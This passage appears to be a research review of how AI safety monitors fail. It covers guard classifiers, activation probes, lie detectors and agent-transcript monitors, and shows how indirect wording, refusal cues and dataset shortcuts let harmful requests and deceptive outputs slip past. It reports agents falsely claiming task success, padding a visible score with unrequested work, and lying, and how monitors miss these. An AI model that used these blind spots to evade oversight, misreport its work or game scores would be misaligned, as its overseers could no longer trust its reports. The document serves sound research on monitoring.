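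The two guards trained on Aegis2 data were barely more sensitive to refusals than to the controls. Aegis2, an NVIDIA dataset, includes 5,200 safe responses that a language model wrote to add variety. Some offer other help, some explain the possible harm and some redirect the conversation, so refusal is only one of several signs of a safe response. This supports the idea that the training data causes the shortcut, but the comparison does not control for differences in the guards' base models and training methods.

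A guard that resists one cue may not resist another. NemoGuard was also trained on Aegis2 data, and it let through 135 harmful prompts after the researchers added words associated with safe prompts.

General-purpose language models can have the same bias when they judge safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 models from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology at the start of one. The models had to choose the safer answer or declare a tie. Nine favoured the apologetic version. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, that version's win rate was 97 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Command R Plus nearly always declared a tie, and Command R preferred the version without the apology. When the two answers came from different models, adding an apology changed the win rate by at most 15 points, so the bias matters much less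 when the answers differ in other ways.

### Explicitness

A guard that checks a user's prompt has no response to read, so a refusal can't mislead it. It can still rely on explicitness, or how directly the wording states the aim. Karne isolates this cue with 647 requests from three public benchmarks, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. One version is the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two models rated the versions' explicitness from 1 to 10, and the averages were 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1, respectively.

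Two people checked 100 of these sets. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They put all three in the intended order only about a third of the time, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The comparison between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the comparison between direct and blunt wording.

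Karne also measured whether the model behind the guard would answer. Gemma-4-31B-IT responded eight times to each version, and Karne counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The table shows what four guards flagged when their thresholds were set to a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat. The last two columns give recall on the indirect versions only.

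| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Indirect, model refuses | Indirect, model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 55% |

Soft wording makes the model more likely to answer a request and the guard less likely to flag it, so the guard is weakest when it is most needed. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of the softer versions, Qwen3Guard 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153. Combining the guards caught few of the missed requests at the same overall false-positive rate.

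gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard least affected by wording, reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. Its scores are so close to 1 that, at this threshold, 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs. Karne therefore took a majority vote over three runs.

The guards don't seem to miss more of the requests Gemma answers just because those requests are mild enough to pass. In each of eight categories of harm, such as fraud or violence, Karne found that the four guards together caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered. For 297 of the 344 requests, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request. Two people who read a sample of 200 answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

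Ambiguity may explain why guards miss some indirect requests, but in one study people recognized the harm in most of the requests that guards missed. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, wrote instructions for a simulated kitchen robot. Each instruction asked for an ordinary task, such as turning on the stove, and gave a reason for it. The researchers kept the task the same but varied whether the instruction implied a harmful purpose, stated it or announced it bluntly. Three guards flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt instructions but at most 6% of the implied ones. Human annotators recognized harm in 82% of the implied ones, although they also saw it in 10% of the harmless controls.

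The robot's control model completed the task in at least 95% of runs, whatever the reason for it, so when the guard missed a harmful request, the robot usually carried it out. The guards' thresholds were set on chat data, which may have put the guards at a disadvantage. Karne and Balaji reset the thresholds using harmless robot instructions, allowing a false positive rate of 1% to 3%. Even then, the robot completed the task without being flagged in 50% to 90% of runs with an implied purpose. The study is small, with five tasks and 51 harmful reasons.

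### The steering test

Rewording a request changes more than its bluntness, because an indirect version may add a story or a pretext. Karne's steering test, which adds the average indirect-to-blunt change to Qwen3Guard's activations, avoids this problem because the text stays the same. Karne computed the change from half of the requests and added it at eight layers while the guard processed answered indirect requests from the other half:

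h′ = h + α·d

Here h is the original activation at a token, d has the direction of the average change and the length of a typical change, and α sets how much of d to add. At α = 1, the activations move as far as they typically would if someone had rewritten the request bluntly. The table gives the share of requests flagged.

| What d represents | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
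| Indirect to blunt, harmful requests | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| The same, without its harm component | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| A random direction | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so merely disturbing the activations does not explain the flags. The second row addresses a more serious worry, that blunt wording might make the guard register the harm more clearly and that d might carry this information. Karne measured a harm direction in the guard, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and removed that component from d. The remainder still raised the share flagged to 85%, although it barely moved the guard's activations along the harm direction.

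In the third row, d comes from rewordings of 450 harmless chat prompts. It moved the activations 3.8 standard deviations along the harm direction, slightly further than the shift from harmful requests did. The guard's apparent measure of harm is therefore partly a measure of bluntness.

The test gives only indirect evidence of how the guard normally reaches a verdict. Information about harm may lie along directions that Karne did not remove, and the altered activations may not match those of any real prompt. Karne tested only one guard this way and regards the result as consistent with the other experiments, not as proof of their findings.

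### Why AUROC stays high

All four guards had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on the direct and blunt requests, and between 0.70 and 0.96 on the indirect ones. The harmless examples in this comparison are ordinary chat, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, fraud or similar topics, so a guard can rank a harmful request above most of them from the topic alone. The scores therefore don't show that the guards recognize harm well and only need a better threshold.

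A classifier that uses only the words and two-word phrases in a prompt can also get a high AUROC. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained one that scored 0.96 to 0.98 on new prompts from the same sources as its training data. Llama Guard 3 scored 1.00 on the same prompts.

The researchers then tested the monitors on 2,248 prompts whose wording or framing suggests the wrong label. The harmful prompts included requests written in slang or technical language and others with a respectable-sounding justification. Some of the harmless prompts had an alarming word swapped in, and others had the elaborate framing of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. Llama Guard 3's AUROC fell to 0.81 and the word-based classifier's fell to 0.75. Mishra and colleagues conclude that AUROC on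 familiar data does not help in choosing between monitors.

Llama Guard 3 also caught requests 4.2 times as often when models refused them as when models answered them, which agrees with Karne's finding on a different set of prompts and 15 other models. The exact ratio is uncertain because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently.

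A looser threshold recovers some of the misses, so the high AUROC has some meaning. When Karne raised the allowed false positive rate from 1% to 10%, WildGuard's misses among the 344 requests fell from 177 to 39, though Llama Guard 3's fell only from 321 to 272. But at that setting a guard flags one in ten ordinary messages, which few services could tolerate.

A false positive rate of 1% can also be harder to maintain on other traffic. Karne reset the thresholds on a second collection of chatbot conversations, which contained more prompts that the guards scored as suspicious. With these thresholds, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 requests and Qwen3Guard missed 330.

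## Do activation probes detect harm or surface patterns?

Activation probes trained on standard datasets rely heavily on phrasing, topic and other signs of where a prompt came from. Many researchers had hoped that probes would depend less on wording than text guards do, because a probe works from what a language model has already computed about a prompt. The activations often contain better evidence of harm, but probes don't learn to use it from ordinary training data.

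### Training a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Choose a layer of the language model and a position in the text, often the last token of the prompt.
2. Run the model on labelled prompts and record the activation vector x at that layer and position for each one.
3. Rescale each coordinate so that it has the same average and spread across the training prompts.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each prompt the raw score s = w·x + b.

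Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimize

Σ ln(1 + e^(−ys)) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy loss introduced earlier, summed over the training prompts. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. The language model does not change.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses the final layer's activations at the last token of the user's message, while *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages the activations over the last eight tokens. Some probes skip the regression and set w to the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activation vectors. In every case, the score changes only when the activation vector moves along the direction of w.

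There were good reasons to expect activation probes to detect harm. Activations carry information forward from earlier tokens, so those at the last token can reflect the meaning of the whole prompt. Researchers had also used probes to detect other abstract properties. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to study image classifiers, and Azaria and Mitchell later trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true.

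Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and Tsatsos trained on only 450 prompts, so high training accuracy is weak evidence of which features a probe uses.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. The same probes caught 0% to 31% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench, two collections of harmful prompts that were not used in training.

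Using a larger model did not help. The probe that caught nothing in HarmBench was trained on ForbiddenQuestions with activations from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. This may be because the prompts in ForbiddenQuestions are questions, while those in Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would do well on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca but classify nearly everything in HarmBench and AdvBench as harmless.

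These figures measure recall at each probe's own threshold, so a probe might still have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Thresholds do transfer badly between datasets. When Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

Word counts separate the familiar datasets nearly as well as probes do. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which score a text by how common its words and short phrases are in each class. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and most exceeded 95%. A probe could therefore score high without detecting harm, though this doesn't prove that it used the same words as the simpler classifier.

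In a further experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded some of the harmless versions, the probes flagged at most 17% of the reworded prompts. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, many of which contain an alarming word.

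The first result is strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing. The rewording result is weaker evidence because the experiment did not include harmful prompts reworded in the same way. Wang's probes tended to label unfamiliar text harmless whatever its content, so rewording may have reduced the flags by making the prompts less familiar.

### What the activations contain

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their experiments support this for the probes they trained, but don't show that the activations lack information about harm. In the training data, harmful aims and the phrasing of the harmful collection nearly always occurred together, so a probe could fit the labels by detecting either. Training favours whichever shifts the activations more.

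When harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets, probes can separate them even at early layers, where the model has done little processing. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a probe on Llama-3-8B separated harmful AdvBench prompts from harmless Alpaca prompts with about 99.7% accuracy at an early, a middle and a late layer. It notes that the probe may have used differences in source, topic or phrasing.

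When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify prompts, the models correctly labelled at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench. This shows that the models can work out whether a request is harmful when asked. But asking changes what a model computes, so the activations for the prompt alone may not contain that judgment.

Researchers can use this effect to improve a probe. Before reading the activations, they add an instruction to classify the input. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that this makes malicious prompts easier to separate across datasets, even when the instruction names the categories only "A" and "B". That version contains no words associated with attacks, so the improvement can't come from trigger words in the instruction.

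*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests more directly what a prompt's activations contain. Schwarz trained probes on five models using 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair had the same topic and a similar form, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. The probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on broad test data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs.

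With thresholds set to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench requests, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. More flexible classifiers trained on the same data raised fewer false alarms but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

The probes had still learned something about harm, because the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores varied so much between pairs that no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate on the remaining pairs was 23% to 33%.

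Schwarz then trained new probes on labelled pairs, and these probes recovered the distinction in all three models he tested. The activations therefore contained information that the original probes had not used. Language models wrote the pairs, so the new probes may partly have learned quirks in how the harmful requests were written.

Unlike Wang's probes, Schwarz's rarely flagged the harmless prompts in XSTest, although both studies used Alpaca as a harmless training set. So not every probe relies on alarming words. But no probe on the prompt can detect everything that makes a request harmful. For example, whether someone has permission to test a company's network may depend on facts that aren't in the prompt.

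### Leaving out whole datasets

Researchers usually test a probe by splitting the available prompts at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then contain prompts from the same datasets, so a probe can score well by identifying which dataset a prompt came from and predicting that dataset's usual label. In Fomin's benchmark, six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets is enough to predict the label.

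Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation prevents this. A researcher trains the probe on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin did this with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, which included jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and ordinary text. Two closely related datasets counted as one.

For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. On three other models, AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.83 and 0.92. The drop extended beyond datasets with a single label to five that contain both, where accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower when the probe had not trained on the dataset being tested.

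Results also varied widely around the average. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench. It caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A developer therefore cannot tell from a good average how a probe will do on a particular new source of prompts.

To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. These features are often easier to interpret than the original coordinates. Fomin trained a linear classifier on them and measured each feature's retention:

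rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the weight on feature j when the classifier trains on every dataset, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is missing. If a feature's weight is 0.8 in the full classifier, 0.7 without one dataset and 0.1 without another, its retention is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. A negative value means removing at least one dataset reverses the feature's effect on the verdict.

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this measure, shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share ranges from 14% to 56% as the cutoff moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

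Some shortcuts identify a dataset, for instance by the formatting of its emails. Others are harder to spot because they look like useful signs of an attack. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, but their weights still collapsed when one dataset was missing.

Retention can also misclassify a useful feature. Because it takes the lowest ratio, a feature that detects a real type of attack will score badly if only one dataset contains that attack. More importantly, removing the 14 shortcuts from the classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it.

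A classifier could nevertheless identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the original activations. The directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those the probe uses to detect attacks. When Fomin removed the main dataset directions from the activations, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect.

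Despite these weaknesses, a probe can do better than a text guard on some attacks. At a threshold where Fomin's probe flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, it caught 53% of indirect prompt injections, in which the malicious instruction is hidden in an email or other document. Llama Guard flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts and caught 27% of the injections. On plain harmful requests, Llama Guard did better, catching 97% while the probe caught 65%.

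### Probes compared with word counts and refusals

Tsatsos's probes clearly used more than individual words. He trained them on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. For example, it pairs a harmless prompt about killing a computer process with a harmful one about killing a person. On types of prompt left out of training, probes on four models had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier that used only the text reached 0.73.

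Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, where the same probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The benchmark's labels came from automated moderation, so some of these false alarms may be justified. Still, the probes seem to respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful.

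A third possibility is that a probe detects the watched model's decision to refuse. This matters because developers want a monitor to catch harmful requests that the model is willing to answer. To test this, Mishra and colleagues ran 38 activation-based monitors on 15 models, using the reworded prompts on which Llama Guard 3 scored 0.81.

They compared each monitor with the model's refusals, setting its threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples, did worse than this when it used the last token of the user's request, and better when it used the last token before the model's reply:

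| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Word-based classifier | 24% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 32% |
| Latent Guard, just before reply | 44% |

To see whether the gain came from the model's own decision, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked at prompts that only one of the two refused. They measured how well each model's monitor picked out that model's refusals, and combined the two AUROC values:

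Π = AUROC_A + AUROC_B − 1

On these prompts, B answers whenever A refuses. If the two monitors gave identical scores, a ranking that matched A's refusals well would match B's equally badly, and Π would be zero. A positive Π means that each monitor's scores track its own model's refusals. For Latent Guard, the median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply.

One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the request, apparently reacting to the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused the prompt, and Latent Guard repeated that mistake, raising a false alarm only at the point just before the reply.

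Linear probes applied just before the reply got worse at catching harmful prompts when trained on more examples labelled for harm, though more such examples should help a probe that measures harm. With 100 examples of each class, the probes caught 8 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did, but with 2,000 they caught 2.5 points fewer. Every monitor that clearly outperformed the refusals also followed the model's decisions closely.

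Part of the apparent gain came from counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized replies, or refusals in different words. A monitor that detects whether the model is going to refuse can pick up such near-refusals, but is poorly suited to catching a harmful request that the model would fully answer.

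Probes at the end of the request are more independent, but they did no better overall than classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text from a separate, smaller model. They did clearly better only on requests framed with a respectable-sounding justification. On those requests, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the equivalent embedding classifier, and it scored higher on all 15 models. So a well-trained probe can find useful information in a model's activations that a simpler summary of the text lacks.

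### Probes for lies and deception

Probes that try to detect when a model is lying face a similar difficulty, because the false statements in their training data often come with an instruction to lie, a fictional character or some other cue. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that early truth probes could fail on something as basic as a negated statement.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on statements made under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play in which a character had a reason to lie. The researchers wrote prompts that led the model to say false things without trying to mislead the user, such as replying sarcastically, playing a game in which only wrong answers were allowed, or reciting an actor's line.

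Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the responses in these three tests. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, or spoke as an alien visiting Earth. When the model played a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the responses and the other probe flagged 4%. The probes' errors therefore depended on their training data as well as on what the model said.

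The lower false positive rates are hard to interpret. A paraphrase often comes with explanatory text, and the score averages over all the tokens in a response, so the added text may dilute any signal from the lie. Some of the alien's statements are also true, such as its claim that Russia is the largest country.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models. The models answered each factual question once as a normal assistant and once as a character who believes something false, such as a flat-earther. Most of the published probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the instruction to play a character appeared only with the false answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

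The researchers removed this cue by placing both answers after the same character instruction. In a separate test, they made the false answer follow a formatting instruction and the true answer violate it. For example, when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's answer was either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for several probes. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

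| Training data | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers in the same context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
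| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The low scores on the formatting test suggest that most of these probes treat following instructions as a sign of honesty. The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data includes questions that the model is told to answer incorrectly, with both the obedient false answer and the disobedient true one. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because it was trained on a similar conflict. Its success with the characters is better evidence, since its training data included no such characters.

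The disagreement about role-play is partly about what counts as a lie. When a model plays a medieval peasant and states the peasant's false beliefs, Gupta and colleagues label the statements honest because the model is openly playing a part. Von Klinski and colleagues label such statements lies because they contradict what the model says as a normal assistant and could still misinform a user. The same flag can therefore be a false alarm in one study and a correct detection in the other. A probe's error rates don't mean much until its developer decides which definition of lying it should use.

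A cue in the test data can also hide how many lies a detector misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated lies that followed an added instruction from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. But at the threshold used in the study, it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The paper cautions that these lies are subtle, so the low figures aren't strong evidence that the detector is broken.

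*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with probes that effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model does not put into words. In one test, the researchers removed the model's chain of thought, asked it whether it had responded truthfully and then applied the probe. Such a follow-up question may bring out information that is less clear in the original activations, but the probe still needs to be tested for other cues. The "Did you lie?" probe in the table also relies on a follow-up question, and its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 once true and false answers shared the same character instruction.

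## What do monitors of reasoning and agent transcripts overlook?

Transcript monitors often have the evidence they need but give it too little weight. A transcript records both what an agent did and what it wrote, so a monitor can in principle check one against the other. But in several experiments, language models accepted an agent's confident claim that it had finished a task, or described an exploit accurately and then did not flag it.

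### Claims of success

A customer-service agent might tell a traveller that a refund has gone through when the airline's database shows no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and tests whether language models can detect it. The main corpus is 9,876 transcripts from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program judged each task by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one, so the verdict did not depend on what the agent said.

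Advani sorted the agents' 1,730 failed tasks by phrases in the agent's closing message. The agent claimed success in 616 and admitted failure or handed the customer to a person in 753. The other 361 were ambiguous. Human review of 200 transcripts confirmed 91.5% of the labels.

Five language models then judged whether the agent had completed the task in 295 transcripts and rated their confidence. One prompt gave them a checklist that included whether the tool calls had succeeded. Three of the models were also tested with the full task specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from real ones.

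| Judge | Whole transcript | With checklist | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.52 | not tested |

The best score from any judge with any prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A judge with the specification could have compared the expected actions with the actual ones, so a lack of information does not explain these scores.

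To find out which cues the judges relied on, Advani compared the false successes with the honest failures. The agent failed in both groups, so a judge that ignored the agent's claims should rank neither group above the other, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5. The values were between 0.18 and 0.30, which means the judges usually rated the false successes as more complete. Three of the judges gave transcripts with confident words such as "successfully" failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) than transcripts that admitted failure.

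Some gap is reasonable, since an agent that reports failure probably did fail. But the gap was almost as large (0.25 to 0.36) after Advani removed the explicit admissions of failure.

In a small but more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success and left the agents' actions unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 cases where the original message explicitly admitted failure. Confident wording alone can therefore change a verdict, but in this test it usually did not.

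Advani also studied 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, where coding agents do tasks in simulated apps and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. The agents recorded success in 1,425 of these runs. The judges had no closing message to read, only the sequence of calls the agent had made to the apps, and their best AUROC was 0.54. Advani concludes that the judges treated a large number of actions as proof of completion.

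The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Every run in this test was a failure, so a judge that correctly called each one a failure could also score about 0.5. Advani also does not report how the judges' scores changed with the number of actions. On the easiest tasks, false successes had fewer calls than honest failures (23 against 37 on average), so a judge that trusted long sequences would have ranked those runs correctly. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well below 0.5, between 0.27 and 0.37, so it favoured the false successes for some reason.

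Simple classifiers trained on word counts did much better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. If reviewers could read a tenth of all transcripts, using the classifier to choose them would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. But the classifier also relies on shortcuts. When Advani trained it on the airline tasks and tested it on the retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67.

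An agent's account of its motives can also mislead a monitor. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) find that a monitor can give more weight to an agent's stated intent than to its actions, even when those actions have not changed.

### Named and unnamed exploits

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a monitor whose prompt names some kinds of misbehaviour will miss another. An agent had to match delivery records to four orders, and it could see a score, the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The monitors' prompts named two ways to cheat: taking unfinished orders off the list and marking orders complete without doing the work.

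A third way to raise the score, which no prompt mentioned, was to add orders that nobody had asked for and complete them. An agent that has finished two of the four required orders scores 2/4 = 0.50. If it adds two extra orders and completes them, its score rises to 4/6 = 0.67, although the task is no closer to being done.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, caught all 10 scripted examples of the named exploits and raised no false alarms on 10 honest runs. It flagged none of the first 5 padding runs and none of 25 more in a replication, though it usually described the padding correctly. It judged each of those 25 runs four times, with different prompts and evidence, and 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra work.

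One of the two prompts told the monitor that only the two named actions counted as manipulation, so a monitor following it would ignore the padding. The other defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without corresponding progress, and gave the named exploits as examples. Padding fits that definition. With this prompt and a full log of the agent's actions, Gemini mentioned the padding in all 25 explanations but never called it manipulation, so it had found the relevant action but had not worked out how it affected the score. It did flag 7 of 25 honest runs.

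A weaker monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 padding runs and none of 25 honest runs when it saw the full log. But all 25 of its explanations falsely described the agent as removing required orders from the list, when it had added unrequired ones. The monitor seems to have flagged the runs because the list changed, without identifying how. If so, it would also flag an agent that had a good reason to edit the list. When Kezendirane also gave it a summary of how each action had changed the records, it again flagged every padding run, but it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest ones.

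The samples are small and less varied than they look. All the padding runs come from one script for one invented task, so the 30 misses are closer to one miss repeated 30 times than to misses on 30 different exploits. The perfect score on named exploits also overstates how well the monitor detects them. A Llama agent acting freely tried a named exploit in 14 of 60 runs, and Gemini caught 9 of those 14 using the broader definition and the most detailed evidence. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14 but, as expected, none of the padding.

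Monitors in real products can also detect a problem and then misfile it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model scored each conversation on the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. In 220 conversations, 114 notes described a fault in the cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. No category fitted these faults, and the model filed 113 of the notes under brand voice.

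None of the conversations failed the product's quality check, but that 0% catch rate is weak evidence of what the model could detect, because the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, and nobody had connected it to the model's scores. Most of these faults also concerned quality rather than safety. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword.

Misclassification is also common in *CompliBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell when a dialogue system breaks its guidelines. Of 208 errors that the researchers analysed by hand, 119 involved choosing the wrong guideline or the wrong stage of the conversation, while only 19 came from ignoring key evidence.

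### False alarms on reasoning

Monitors that read a model's chain of thought can also flag too much. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a professor favoured a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then read the reasoning and the response, looking for signs that the model had followed the hint. Yang and colleagues measured the monitor's over-sensitivity as

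over-sensitivity = (share of responses flagged) × (share of answers the hint did not change)

For Qwen3-14B, this came to 54.7%. The corresponding measure of misses, the share of responses not flagged multiplied by the share of answers that switched to the hint, was only 2.3%.

These figures are products of two rates, not counts of false alarms. The product equals the true overlap only if the monitor flags changed and unchanged answers equally often, which a useful monitor would not do. But two rates whose product is 0.547 must add up to at least 1.48, so in at least 48% of cases the monitor must have flagged an answer that the hint had not changed. This minimum is approximate because the published figure averages eight kinds of hint, but the true share must still be large. A few of those flags may be justified, since a model can misuse a hint in its reasoning and still keep its original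 answer.

Yang and colleagues think the monitor focuses on local phrasing, such as a mention of the hint, and overlooks that the model then resisted the hint. Their evidence is examples and correlations, and they did not change the phrasing and rerun the monitor. Mentions of the hint also cannot explain most of the flags. The paper reports that, for every kind of hint, the monitor flagged Qwen3-14B's responses at least 3.5 times as often as the model mentioned the hint.

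Sometimes the reasoning does not contain the evidence. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks built around reasoning that omits or misrepresents what caused a model's behaviour. Leading language models with carefully optimized prompts often did no better than chance, and neither did human reviewers. Scores were often higher on data similar to the training examples, but the paper attributes many of these higher scores to shortcuts specific to each dataset.

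### Naming what to check

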